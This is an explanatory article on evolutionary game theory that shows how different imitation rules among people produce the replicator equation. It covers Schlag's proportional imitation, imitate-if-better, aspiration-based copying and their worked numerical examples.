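# Imitation rules and the replicator dynamics: how copying the successful shapes a population

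## What does it mean for copying to follow the replicator equation?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else is doing. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal conflict, where a behaviour spreads because the animals that show it leave more offspring. Economists and physicists later carried it over to people, who can also take up a behaviour because they have seen it pay off for somebody else. The field's best-known formula is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. (The rate is a percentage rate, so a strategy with share x gains x times that difference per unit of time.)

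Some imitation rules, added up over a large population, produce exactly the replicator equation, while others that sound similar do not. Telling them apart takes a short calculation, which starts with the game.

### Games played by a whole population

*Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) opens with commuters choosing a road to work. A driver's delay depends on the route and on how many others take it, and no single driver noticeably affects the traffic. In a population game such as this, many people choose from the same short list of strategies, and each person's payoff depends only on their own strategy and on the population state, the list of shares of the population using each strategy. If half the drivers take the motorway, three tenths the coast road and the rest the back lanes, the state is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

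Let x_i be the share of the population using strategy i, and F_i the payoff to strategy i at the current state. F_i generally changes as the state changes. For example, a back lane gets slower as more drivers use it.

Theorists most often study the case where people meet in random pairs and play a two-person game. If a_ij is what a person gets from playing i against someone who plays j, then a user of i gets on average F_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j, where each kind of opponent is weighted by how common it is. This formula does not describe traffic, because extra cars barely increase delays on an empty road but increase them steeply on a full one. The derivation below works for traffic too.

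Two pairwise games come up often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators would. In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other. The physicist Helbing, in *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations* (1998), gives as examples the contest between VHS and Betamax video and the side on which pedestrians pass each other.

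A Nash equilibrium is a state in which nobody could get a higher payoff by being the only one to switch strategies. In a population, this means that every strategy in use has a payoff at least as high as that of every other available strategy. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, in which everyone defects. A coordination game with two conventions has an equilibrium at each convention and a third at the mixture where both have the same payoff.

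One way to predict behavior in a large population is to specify what people do when they reconsider their strategies, and then work out how the population's behavior changes as a result. The traditional argument for expecting a Nash equilibrium is instead that players understand the game and correctly predict what the others will do, which Sandholm considers too demanding when there are thousands of players.

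### Counting who switches

Sandholm assumes that people reconsider their strategies only occasionally, and that when they do, they react to current payoffs without forecasting future ones. In the model, each person has an imaginary alarm clock that rings at random times, and may switch strategies when it rings. For every pair of strategies i and j, a switching rule specifies the rate ρ_ij at which users of i switch to j, given the current payoffs and state.

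Under an imitation rule, people can copy a strategy only after seeing someone use it. If each person observes one other person at random, a user of i sees a user of j with probability x_j, then copies them at a rate r_ij that may depend on both their payoffs. The rule therefore has the form ρ_ij = x_j r_ij.

The mean dynamic is the equation for the expected change in the population state when everyone uses a given rule. For strategy i it is inflow minus outflow:

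dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j ρ_ji − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij

The first sum counts the people switching to i from every other strategy, and the second counts the people leaving it. The equation does not yet assume anything about how success affects switching. It gives the expected change, and a real population fluctuates around the path it predicts, but over any fixed period these fluctuations shrink towards zero as the population grows.

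Now put the imitation form into it. The flow from j to i becomes x_j x_i r_ji and the flow from i to j becomes x_i x_j r_ij. Both carry the same factor x_i x_j, because users of i and users of j come across each other equally often whichever of them is the one reconsidering. Hence

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_i x_j (r_ji − r_ij)

Only the difference between the two copying rates is left, and most of what follows rests on that.

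### Copying in proportion to the payoff gap

Under pairwise proportional imitation, a person looks at one other person and, if that person did better, copies them with probability proportional to the payoff gap. The rule is written r_ij = [F_j − F_i]₊, where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

Take any two strategies i and j. The flow from j to i is x_i x_j [F_i − F_j]₊, and the flow back is x_i x_j [F_j − F_i]₊. These are one-way streets, and at any moment at least one of them is empty. Suppose i pays more. Then the flow back is zero and the net gain to i is x_i x_j (F_i − F_j). Suppose instead that j pays more. Then the first flow is zero and i loses x_i x_j (F_j − F_i), which is the same as gaining x_i x_j (F_i − F_j), a negative number. Either way the two one-sided flows combine into

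x_i x_j (F_i − F_j)

What remains is to add up over all the strategies j:

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j (F_i − F_j) = x_i (F_i − Σ_j x_j F_j)

The second step holds because the shares sum to one. The last sum weights each strategy's payoff by its share, so it is the population's average payoff. The result is the replicator equation.

Each person compares payoffs with one randomly chosen stranger, without knowing the population's average payoff or trying to beat it. Random strangers earn that payoff on average, so, averaged over many such comparisons, each person is compared with the whole population.

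Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so that the gap between two payoffs can serve as the probability of copying the better strategy. A fifth of the population uses strategy A, which has a payoff of 0.8, and the rest use B, which has a payoff of 0.5. Everyone reconsiders once. A fifth of the B users look at an A user, and they make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of the population. The payoff gap is 0.3, so three in ten of them copy A, which moves 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048 of the population from B to A. A users who look at B users don't switch, so A's share rises from 0.2 to 0.248. The replicator equation gives the same increase. The average payoff is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56, A's payoff is 0.24 above that, and A's share therefore grows by 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048.

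If payoffs fall in a different range, people can divide the gap by the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, so that the result is still a valid probability. The textbook chapter *Mean Dynamics* shows that this multiplies the whole equation by a constant. The population then follows the same path at a different speed.

If the two payoffs stayed at 0.8 and 0.5, A's share would grow by about 0.056 in the next round. Its growth would peak at 0.075 a round when half the population used A, then slow as fewer B users remained to switch. This is the S-shaped logistic curve often seen in the spread of new products. In most games, though, the payoffs change as the shares do, and copying can lead to less desirable outcomes.

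Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. When a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator can expect 3x and a defector 1 + 4x. Defectors always earn 1 + x more, so cooperation shrinks from any starting mix. If almost everyone cooperates at first, the average payoff falls from near 3 towards 1, even though each person who switches has copied someone who was doing better.

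Copying can also eliminate the better of two conventions, as a coordination game from Sandholm shows. The first convention gives its users a payoff of x_1, the share of the population following it, and the second gives 2x_2, twice the share following it. Everyone would be better off if they all followed the second. But if only 30 per cent do, they get 0.6 while the rest get 0.7, and copying drives the second convention out. It spreads only if more than a third of the population already follows it. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the shares under the replicator equation circle the equilibrium for ever on closed loops.

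### Other rules with the same mean dynamic

Only the difference r_ji − r_ij matters, so any copying rule for which it equals F_i − F_j leads to the replicator equation. In the simplest alternative, a person looks at someone at random and copies them with probability equal to the other's payoff, ignoring their own. *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (Como, Fagnani and Zino, 2020) lists this rule, with a constant added to keep the rate positive, alongside pairwise proportional imitation. Both rules give the same equation in a well-mixed population.

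In the worked example, 0.16 of the population are B users looking at A users. They now copy with probability 0.8, so 0.128 move to A. Another 0.16 are A users looking at B users, and half of them copy, so 0.08 move to B. The net movement to A is again 0.048, but nearly 21 per cent of the population switched, including 8 per cent who gave up the better strategy for the worse one. Under the proportional rule, just under 5 per cent switched, all of them to the better strategy.

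Helbing gives a family of such rules, in which the copying rate is a constant, plus λ times the other person's payoff, minus (1 − λ) times one's own. Every value of λ yields the replicator equation. When λ is 1, this is the rule just described, and when λ is 0, people copy whoever they happen to see because they are dissatisfied. Helbing has two reservations about the family, though neither affects the algebra. People will sometimes copy someone who is doing worse, and some of the rates will be negative, and so meaningless, unless the constant is large enough. A record of how a strategy's share rose over time can't be used to distinguish these rules, so testing them requires data on who switched after seeing what.

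Proportional copying still leads to the replicator equation when people compare payoffs from single encounters instead of averages. The derivation let them compare F_i with F_j, the average earnings of the two strategies, but a real observer more often sees how one person fared in one encounter. The cancellation works for any pair of observed payoffs, since the upward flow minus the downward flow is always the gap between them, and the average of the gaps is the gap between the averages. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) gives a simple proof, because modellers commonly simulate copying from single encounters and an accessible proof seemed to be missing. The choice between single and average payoffs can matter in a simulation. In a majority-vote game, all players have the same average payoff even though their payoffs in a given round differ, so the mix of strategies would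 never change in a population that copied on averages.

Under a rule called imitate if better, people look at one other person and always copy them if that person's payoff was higher. In the example, all 0.16 of the population who see an A user now switch, more than three times as many as before, and the number would still be 0.16 if A's payoff were 0.51. According to *Mean Dynamics*, when people compare average payoffs under this rule, a strategy grows at a rate equal to the share of people with lower payoffs than its users minus the share with higher payoffs. Growth therefore depends on how payoffs rank rather than on the size of the gaps, unlike in the replicator equation. The Fermi rule, an S-shaped response to the gap, comes close to the replicator equation only while gaps are small.

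The equation also depends on whom people look at. In *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024) keep the proportional response but let people look more often at strategies similar to their own. For example, a driver might compare departure times by car and seldom think about the train. This leads to a different equation from the replicator equation. A strategy that does well compared with the whole population but badly compared with similar strategies can become less common, because its users mostly see the similar ones.

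Sandholm (2005), in *Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, grants some truth to the criticism that the choice of rule is arbitrary and so are the conclusions, but answers that similar rules lead to qualitatively similar aggregate behaviour. For a broad family of copying rules with random sampling, the mean dynamic is monotone, meaning that strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates. This determines which strategies gain on others, but not how fast. The mean dynamic need not be monotone when people mostly watch others like themselves.

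### From births to imitation

Taylor and Jonker derived the replicator equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1978) without assuming that individuals copy each other. John Maynard Smith and George Price had proposed in 1973 that a population is stable if a small group of deviants would always do worse than the rest. Taylor and Jonker wanted to describe how a population moves when it is away from such a state. They imagined individuals who keep one strategy for life and pass it to their offspring. If the number using strategy i grows at rate r_i, then by the quotient rule its share of the population grows at r_i minus the average growth rate. Using payoffs as the growth rates gives the replicator equation. The average is subtracted because shares must sum to one, so a type whose numbers are rising still loses share if everyone else multiplies faster.

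They remarked that individuals might instead "tend to switch to strategies that are doing well", but they modelled only reproduction. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the equation in 1983, borrowing "replicator" from Richard Dawkins. As Sandholm recounts, they also explained that the equation was equivalent to much older models in population ecology and genetics.

Explaining the replicator equation through births suits human behaviour poorly, since people change their habits many times in a life. In *A stochastic behavioral model and a 'microscopic' foundation of evolutionary game theory* (1996), Helbing objected that the equation had so far been justified only at the level of the group, by assuming that shares grow in line with success. Helbing's derivation starts from individuals who meet in pairs, and uses a method from statistical physics. In *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral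 Changes by Pair Interactions*, Helbing allows people who meet to imitate each other, to avoid doing the same thing as the other, or to compromise on something new. The model reduces to the replicator equation when people only imitate, and copy at a rate equal to the payoff gap when the other person's behaviour has the higher payoff and at a rate of zero otherwise. Helbing later called this the proportional imitation rule and traced it to *Interrelations between Stochastic Equations for Systems with Pair Interactions* (1992).

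In the late 1980s and early 1990s, by Sandholm's account, economists still described agents as born with a fixed strategy, their numbers rising and falling with birth and death rates. Jonas Björnerstedt and Jörgen Weibull then derived a range of imitative dynamics from explicit rules for how individuals switch strategies. In 1998, Karl Schlag arrived at the proportional rule by asking which way of copying is best for the copier.

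## Why copy in proportion to how much better the other did?

Many copying rules lead to the replicator equation, and the derivation gives no reason to prefer pairwise proportional imitation to the rest. Nor does it explain why people shouldn't always copy someone who is doing better. Schlag's answer, in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998), is that when payoffs are partly random, people who always copy the better result can drift towards the worse choice.

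### What the copier knows

Some people eat out every week and choose among the same few restaurants. A good restaurant sometimes serves a bad meal, so one visit is weak evidence of its quality. Economists call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a slot machine with several levers.

In Schlag's model, everyone in a finite population chooses repeatedly from the same list of actions (called actions rather than strategies because there is no opponent yet). Action i has a payoff distribution with mean π_i. People don't know these distributions, only that every payoff lies between α and ω. After each round, each person sees the action and latest payoff of one other person, then chooses what to do next without remembering anything from earlier rounds.

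Schlag also assumes that sampling is symmetric, so that any person c is as likely to see d as d is to see c. This holds if people look at random strangers, or if they live on a circle and each looks at one of their nearest neighbours.

People want an improving rule, one that never lowers expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions and the current population state. This can mean the expected payoff of a newcomer who replaces a random member of the population and takes over that member's action, or the population's expected average payoff when everyone uses the same rule. The two conditions are equivalent because the newcomer is equally likely to replace anyone.

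Never switching meets the condition trivially. Always copying whoever one sees also meets it, because on average as many people switch from one action to another as switch the other way, so the share using each action doesn't change. It is harder to find a rule that sometimes does better than never switching, and never does worse.

### Luck and the better result

An improving rule can't send people to an action they have not just seen. Suppose a rule did so after a person got x from action i and saw someone get y from action j. In Schlag's counterexample, the whole population uses i or j, both actions pay x, y or ω with equal probability, and every other action always pays α. Switching between i and j doesn't change a person's expected payoff, but switching to any other action lowers it. Even someone who has just received the lowest possible payoff, and has seen another person get the same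 from the same action, should stay with that action, because both may have been unlucky and the untried actions may never pay more.

This leaves imitation rules. With symmetric sampling, as in the previous section, only the net flow between actions i and j matters, which is the flow from i to j minus the flow back. Since a population might be using just those two actions, the net flow between any two actions has to go to the one with the higher mean payoff, even though people see only single payoffs.

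In an example with payoffs between 0 and 1, a safe action always pays 0.3, while a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble is the better choice because its mean payoff is 0.4. Under imitate if better, a safe user who looks at a gambler switches if the gambler has just won, with probability 0.4. A gambler who looks at a safe user switches if their own gamble has just failed, with probability 0.6. The net flow per meeting is therefore 0.2 towards the safe action, which is the worse one.

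Under proportional imitation, a safe user who meets a winning gambler copies them with probability 0.7, the gap between their payoffs. Gamblers win with probability 0.4, so the overall probability of this switch is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A losing gambler copies a safe user with probability 0.3, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 overall. The net flow towards the gamble is therefore 0.10, the difference between the two mean payoffs. The gamble gains users even though it loses more often than it wins, because the payoff gap is larger when it wins and people copy in proportion to that gap.

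Suppose a safe action pays x, which is less than the midpoint of the range. Schlag shows that imitate if better then fails whenever the gamble's chance of losing is between one half and (ω − x)/(ω − α). In the example, those limits are 0.5 and 0.7.

*Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) studies a population whose members imitate if better on the basis of such single payoffs. The mean dynamic is not monotone, and its resting states do not always coincide with the game's Nash equilibria. But the population still abandons any strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever opponents do, and it stays near a strict equilibrium (one where anyone who deviated would do worse) if it starts close enough.

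### Why the response has to be linear

A gamble of the same kind shows that no other shape of response will do. Let g(x, y) be the probability that a user of i who got x copies a user of j who got y, minus the probability that the user of j would copy the user of i. Let i always pay x, and let j pay a lower amount y with probability λ and a higher amount z otherwise. The net flow towards j is

λ g(x, y) + (1 − λ) g(x, z)

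Action j has the higher mean when λ is below (z − x)/(z − y), and the lower mean when λ is above it. The net flow can't be negative in the one case or positive in the other, so it must be zero exactly at the dividing value. Putting that value in for λ and rearranging gives

g(x, y)/(y − x) = g(x, z)/(z − x)

Net switching per unit of payoff gap is therefore the same for every loss and every win. Swapping the roles of the two actions shows that it doesn't depend on x either.

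Schlag's Theorem 1 puts the pieces together. A rule is improving if and only if it is an imitation rule and, for every two actions i and j, there is a constant σ_ij between 0 and 1/(ω − α), the same in both directions, such that

g(x, y) = σ_ij (y − x)

Such rules work because the payoff gaps average out to the gap between the means, as in the previous section. The expected net flow from i to j is therefore σ_ij (π_j − π_i), which always runs toward the strategy with the higher mean payoff. With a curved response, or a step response as in imitate if better, the flow depends on the spread of the payoffs as well as their means.

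The slope has an upper limit because g is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1 even at the largest possible payoff gap. If payoffs were unbounded, the slope would have to be zero, and no rule could do better than never switching without risking doing worse in some situations.

It also follows that any improving rule with a positive slope involves chance, but people need not randomize deliberately. Schlag credits the economist Antonio Cabrales with the idea that proportional copying can also arise from a varying cost of switching. If the cost on each occasion is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full payoff range, people who switch whenever the gap exceeds the cost will switch with probability proportional to the gap.

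### Choosing among the improving rules

For each pair of actions, the expected rise in the average payoff is proportional to σ_ij (π_j − π_i)². The difference in means is squared because it increases both the number of people who move and what each of them gains. A steeper slope is therefore better in every situation, and Schlag calls an improving rule dominant if it has the steepest slope allowed, 1/(ω − α), for every pair. No other improving rule has a higher expected gain in any population state or for any payoff distributions. Schlag found it surprising that such rules exist.

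If half the population takes the safe action and half the gamble, the average payoff is 0.35. One round of proportional imitation at the steepest slope raises it to 0.3525 in expectation, but one round of "imitate if better" lowers it to 0.345.

Because the theorem fixes only the difference between the two flows, many rules are dominant. Ertner (2022), in *Social learning under heterogeneous preferences*, a master's thesis that Schlag supervised, sets out four basic ones. This is how they perform in the safe-or-gamble example, with imitate if better for comparison:

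| Rule, for payoffs between 0 and 1 | Safe user copies gambler | Gambler copies safe user | Net flow to the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a better result with probability equal to the gap (proportional imitation) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Copy with probability equal to the other's payoff | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Copy with probability equal to 1 minus one's own payoff | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Always copy, except after doing better, when the probability is 1 minus the gap | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
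| Imitate if better | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

The dominant rules are equally good on average, so Schlag gives other reasons to prefer proportional imitation. It is the only dominant rule under which nobody ever copies a person who did worse, so nobody loses by switching if payoffs involve no luck. It also involves the least switching, because every dominant rule produces the same net flow for any two observed payoffs, and proportional imitation does so without anyone switching in the opposite direction. When everyone in a finite population uses the same dominant rule, the average payoff in the next round varies least under proportional imitation. Schlag conjectures that the rule also gives the average payoff the best chance of rising.

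These are tie-breakers, and weaker than the theorem. Someone who doesn't mind frequent switching has little reason to care about them, and someone who can't see other people's payoffs has to use the rule in the table's third row.

### From one copier to a population

If everyone uses a dominant rule and looks at a random other person, then in a large population the share p_i of action i changes in one round to

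p_i + p_i (π_i − π̄)/(ω − α)

where π̄ is the population's average payoff. This is the replicator equation in discrete rounds. Schlag proves that a large enough population very probably stays close to this path for any number of rounds fixed in advance. The result does not describe where a population of a given size ends up eventually.

In the example, proportional imitation takes gamblers from 10 to 90 per cent of a large population in about 44 rounds. Under "imitate if better", they fall from 90 to 10 per cent in about 22 rounds, even though gambling is the better action.

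The argument extends to games, where luck depends on whom one meets. *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag 1994), an earlier version of the paper, models two populations, such as buyers and sellers, whose members meet in random pairs. Suppose a seller's first action pays 5 against one kind of buyer and 0 against the other, while the second action pays 2 and 1. If 40 per cent of buyers are of the first kind, the first action earns 2 on average and the second earns 1.4. But a user of the first action earns more than a user of the second only after meeting the first kind of buyer. Under imitate if better, the net flow is again 0.2 per comparison towards the action that earns less on average.

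Sellers can make such mistakes even when they know the game. Schlag considers sellers who know all the payoffs and choose the best response to the two buyers they have evidence about, their own and the observed seller's. In this game they pick the second action only if both buyers were of the second kind, which has probability 0.36. If a tenth of sellers used the second action before, 36 per cent use it afterwards, and the average payoff falls from 1.94 to about 1.78.

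Proportional imitation is still the preferred rule in this setting, and the shares in both populations follow a discrete replicator equation. But the guarantee is weaker than in a bandit, where an improving rule raises the average payoff people go on to earn. In a game, the rule raises only what they would earn if their opponents kept behaving as they do now, so copying can still lower everyone's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

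### Competition between rules

People might also come to use a rule because those who use other rules do worse. In *On the Evolution of Imitative Behavior*, Björnerstedt and Schlag (1996) let rules compete in a population facing a two-armed bandit, with each rule's share following the replicator equation. They found that strictly improving rules (those with a positive slope) are neutrally stable whatever the two payoff distributions are, meaning that a rare rival may earn as much as the established rule but not more.

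An appendix to Schlag's paper sketches the reasoning, which assumes that selection among rules is slow compared with copying. If nearly everyone uses a rule that is not improving, there is some bandit in which they do not all settle on the better action. A few people who always play that action then earn more, and their numbers grow. They lose this advantage when nearly everyone else uses a strictly improving rule, because the others all reach the better action before the people who always play it become common, and both groups then earn the same.

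This supports strictly improving rules as a class rather than proportional imitation in particular. A rule with a flatter slope, or any other rule in the table with a net flow of 0.10, would qualify too. The argument also holds only if payoffs stay stable long enough for the copiers to catch up. Kaarbøe (2003) observed that only some of the work on evolution in games let different behavioural rules interact, and that nearly all of it assumed a stable environment.

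### When the assumptions fail

The case for proportional imitation depends heavily on requiring improvement in every situation, and a person with some idea of what to expect may reasonably reject that requirement. Suppose one action yields 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, and another yields 0.4 or 0.8. Users of the better action come out ahead in three meetings out of four, so the rule "imitate if better" produces a net flow of 0.5 towards it, five times as much as proportional imitation. Schlag shows that "imitate if better" is safe whenever actions differ in their mean payoffs but not in the pattern of luck around them. People who know that they face problems like this give up speed by copying proportionally. Schlag replies that anyone who picks a rule that is not improving has implicitly decided that gains in some situations outweigh losses in others, and that the model is about people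 with no basis for such a judgement.

An improving rule raises expected payoffs only on average over everyone's positions. A gambler who has just lost and copies a safe user gives up 0.1 in expected payoff. In the 1994 version, Schlag considers requiring that nobody lose in expectation, whatever their current action, and finds that people would then never switch, since anyone might already be using the best action. The model's copiers also ignore that others are adjusting at the same time. Schlag defends this as nearly correct when people seldom observe anyone, because then few others adjust in the same round.

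Underestimating how much payoffs can differ does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose people in the safe-or-gamble example wrongly believe that payoffs never differ by more than 0.4, and copy with probability equal to the gap divided by 0.4, capped at 1. Safe users then always copy a gambler who has won, so the flow to the gamble is 0.40. Gamblers who have lost copy safe users with probability 0.75, so the flow back is 0.45, and the gamble loses ground even though it is the better action. If people instead believe that payoffs can differ by as much as 10, the population moves in the right direction, but at a tenth of the speed. Cautious people should therefore assume a wide range. Schlag acknowledges that people must know some bound, but points out that they need to know little else. They don't need to know that they are playing a game, or even what all the available actions are, as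 long as they can recognise and adopt the actions they see.

Symmetric sampling covers any arrangement in which people who meet learn about each other, even if people observe nobody in some rounds. It does not cover a celebrity whom thousands watch but who watches none of them. If gamblers saw safe users twice as often as safe users saw gamblers, the flow to the safe action would be 0.36 for every 0.28 away from it, and proportional imitation would spread the safe action even though it is worse.

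The lack of memory is less realistic, since most people remember more than one meal at a restaurant. Someone who kept records could estimate the mean payoffs, and Schlag notes that if people knew the expected payoffs of their own action and the one they saw, imitate if better would be the only dominant rule. Proportional copying allows for luck, and it becomes unnecessary as luck averages out. No dominant rule exists once people see two others instead of one. Schlag offers proportional copying as a benchmark, and as a rule to use while gathering the information a more elaborate method needs. In the 1994 version, Schlag also argues for forgetting, because old results may mislead if payoffs keep changing.

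The model's result is least robust when people differ in what is good for them. Hedlund and Oyarzun (2016), in *Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, give the example of a farmer who sees high profits from hybrid maize on a distant farm, but would have to pay much more for seed and fertiliser. In their model, two types of people have different best actions. Everyone copies with a probability that is linear in the payoff gap, after adjusting the other person's payoff by an unbiased signal of how their circumstances differ. Even with this signal, the population never reaches a state where everyone uses the action that is best for them. Either everyone ends up with the action that is best for one type, or each type remains split between the two actions.

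The losses can be large. Suppose each type would gain 0.2, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, by using its own best action. With the strongest response to payoffs that the model allows, its formulas imply that members of a type making up less than 45 per cent of the population all end up using the other type's best action. Their own best action becomes rare, so they seldom see anyone using it. If the types are equally numerous, only 55 per cent of each end up using their own best action. People do better if they mostly see others of their own type.

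Zusai (2017), in *Nonaggregable evolutionary dynamics under payoff heterogeneity*, shows that when there are lasting differences between people and switching responds to the size of the gain, the overall shares of the strategies are generally not enough to determine how those shares will change. One then has to track each type separately instead of using a single replicator equation for the whole population.

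Ertner proves that no strictly improving rule exists when there are two types. If everyone already uses their own favourite action, a rule with a positive slope will still make some people switch, which can only make them worse off. But if both types prefer the same action, even by different margins, every dominant rule leads both of them to it. If they prefer different actions, a version of proportional imitation has the smallest worst-case loss from one round to the next of all the dominant rules, tied with the rule that ignores the other person's payoff. That loss is a quarter of the payoff range, and it falls on a tiny minority who all use their favourite action while everyone around them uses the other.

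## What if people copy because they are dissatisfied?

People often can't tell how well a choice has worked out for someone else. A diner may know where a colleague eats without knowing how good the food is. But the diner knows when their own meal was bad, and may then try the colleague's restaurant. This kind of copying can also produce the replicator equation.

Schlag calls the dominant rule that ignores the other person's payoff the proportional reviewing rule. When payoffs lie between α and ω, a person who got x copies whoever they see with probability (ω − x)/(ω − α). Schlag notes that Björnerstedt and Weibull had already used a variant of this rule, in work that led to *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (1996). In *Learning To Be Imperfect* (1995), Gale, Binmore and Samuelson explained such a rule by giving each person an aspiration level, the payoff below which they are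 dissatisfied and look for another strategy.

### Leaving and staying

In the model of Gale and colleagues, people reconsider at random times. Someone who does so has an aspiration level that is equally likely to be anywhere between m and M, a range that contains all the payoffs. If they use strategy i, their payoff F_i falls short with probability

q_i = (M − F_i)/(M − m)

A dissatisfied person picks a random member of the population and copies them, whatever that person earned. Users of i therefore leave at rate x_i q_i. The dissatisfied make up a share q̄ = Σ_j x_j q_j of everyone who reconsiders, and a fraction x_i of them pick a user of i. (Some were using i already and so return to it.) Inflow minus outflow is

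dx_i/dt = x_i q̄ − x_i q_i = x_i (q̄ − q_i)

Because q_i is linear in the payoff, q̄ depends only on the average payoff F̄ and equals (M − F̄)/(M − m). Subtracting q_i cancels M in the numerator and leaves

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i − F̄)/(M − m)

This is the replicator equation multiplied by a constant, which changes only the speed. When aspirations span a wider range, a given payoff gap has less effect on the chance that someone abandons their strategy, so the population changes more slowly.

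In the earlier example, a fifth of the population use A, with a payoff of 0.8, and the rest use B, with a payoff of 0.5. Suppose aspirations are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then a fifth of A users and half of B users are dissatisfied, which comes to 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44 of the population. A fifth of these people, or 0.088 of the population, pick an A user to copy. A loses 0.04 and gains 0.088, so its share rises by 0.048, the same as under proportional imitation. A grows because its users are less likely than B users to leave, even though dissatisfied people copy A only in proportion to its share.

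Gale and colleagues prefer to treat a person's aspiration level as fixed and let payoffs fluctuate around their average, which gives the same mathematics as a random aspiration level. They claimed only that equations of the same general type as the replicator equation deserved attention, not that the replicator equation was the one right model of learning.

Gale and colleagues wanted such an equation to explain behavior in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. Standard theory predicts that responders will accept any amount and that proposers will offer next to nothing, but in the first experiment on the game the most common offer was half. Gale and colleagues computed what the replicator equation predicts when the sum is 40 and every strategy starts out equally common. Offers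 settled at 9. Refusing a low offer costs a responder money, but once enough responders do it, proposers stop making low offers. Responders who would refuse them then earn almost as much as everyone else and are hardly more likely to be dissatisfied, so they persist.

The result depends on which side makes more mistakes. When a small fraction of each population misread the game and chose at random, offers settled at 7 if proposers and responders erred equally often. They stayed at 9 if responders erred ten times as often as proposers, but fell to 2 or 3 if proposers erred ten times as often as responders, because responders lose more by refusing low offers when such offers keep coming. Gale and colleagues present copying as a model of social evolution rather than of learning in the laboratory, where subjects usually can't see what others are doing.

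### The cost of extra switching

Dissatisfied copying and proportional imitation produce the same net flow from the safe payoff of 0.3 to the better but riskier gamble. But total switching is nearly three times as high under dissatisfied copying, where safe users switch with probability 0.7 and gamblers with probability 0.6. Under proportional imitation, those probabilities are 0.28 and 0.18.

In a large population the extra moves cancel out, but in a small one they may not. If people reconsider one at a time and new payoffs are drawn each time, the change in the number of gamblers has the same average under both rules, but its variance is nearly three times as large under dissatisfied copying.

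Suppose ten people start out evenly split. The population stops changing once everyone uses the same action, which takes five more switches in one direction than in the other. Under dissatisfied copying, there are seven switches to the gamble for every six away from it, so the odds that the gamble takes over are (7/6)⁵ to 1, a probability of about 68 per cent. Under proportional imitation, the ratio is 28 to 18 and the probability is about 90 per cent. Dissatisfied copiers therefore all end up with the worse action in nearly a third of these groups, even though their rule is just as good on average from one round to the next. With a hundred people split evenly, the odds that the gamble takes over are more than 2,000 to 1 even under dissatisfied copying.

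### Other spreads of aspirations

The equation dx_i/dt = x_i (q̄ − q_i) holds however the chance of leaving a strategy depends on payoffs. If that chance always falls as the payoff rises, strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates, so the dynamic is monotone. The dynamic is the replicator equation only if the chance falls linearly with the payoff.

For example, suppose everyone has an aspiration level of 0.5, and payoffs are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2. Users of a strategy with an average payoff of 0.4 are dissatisfied 69 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for a strategy that averages 0.6, so the better strategy's growth rate is 0.38 higher. The payoff gap is the same between strategies that average 0.8 and 1.0, but nearly everyone is satisfied with either, so the growth rates differ by only 0.06 and the population shifts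 to the better strategy more slowly.

Even monotonicity requires luck to affect all strategies alike. Gale and colleagues assume this, and note that more realistic assumptions would make the dynamics more complex. Consider the safe action and the gamble again. If everyone's aspiration level is 0.25, safe users are always satisfied and never leave, while gamblers leave whenever they lose, so the gamble dies out although it pays more on average. If everyone's aspiration level is 0.35, safe users are never satisfied, and the net flow to the gamble is 0.4, four times as large as under the proportional rule. A population with a single fixed aspiration level may therefore learn very fast or settle on the worse strategy. Spreading aspiration levels evenly over the whole payoff range prevents such errors, because then only a strategy's average payoff matters.

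### Muddling through

*Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson 1994, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1997) builds a full model on a fixed aspiration level and random payoff shocks. A finite population plays a game with two strategies. People play so often between decisions that each person's average reward reflects the whole population, but their reward also includes an individual shock, such as a run of bad luck. When a person reconsiders, they compare their reward, including the shock, with the aspiration level Δ and abandon their strategy if the reward falls short. If π is the expected reward and G(z) is the probability that the shock is below z, they abandon their strategy with probability G(Δ − π).

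Dissatisfied people then pick someone at random and usually copy them. Occasionally they choose a strategy at random instead, which is the model's only source of experimentation. If the shocks are uniform over a wide enough range, the chance of abandoning a strategy is linear in its reward, as in the derivation above. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) extends the model to any number of strategies and shows that, when two strategies are in use, the population is more likely to move towards the one with the higher reward. It assumes that even the best strategy sometimes disappoints its users.

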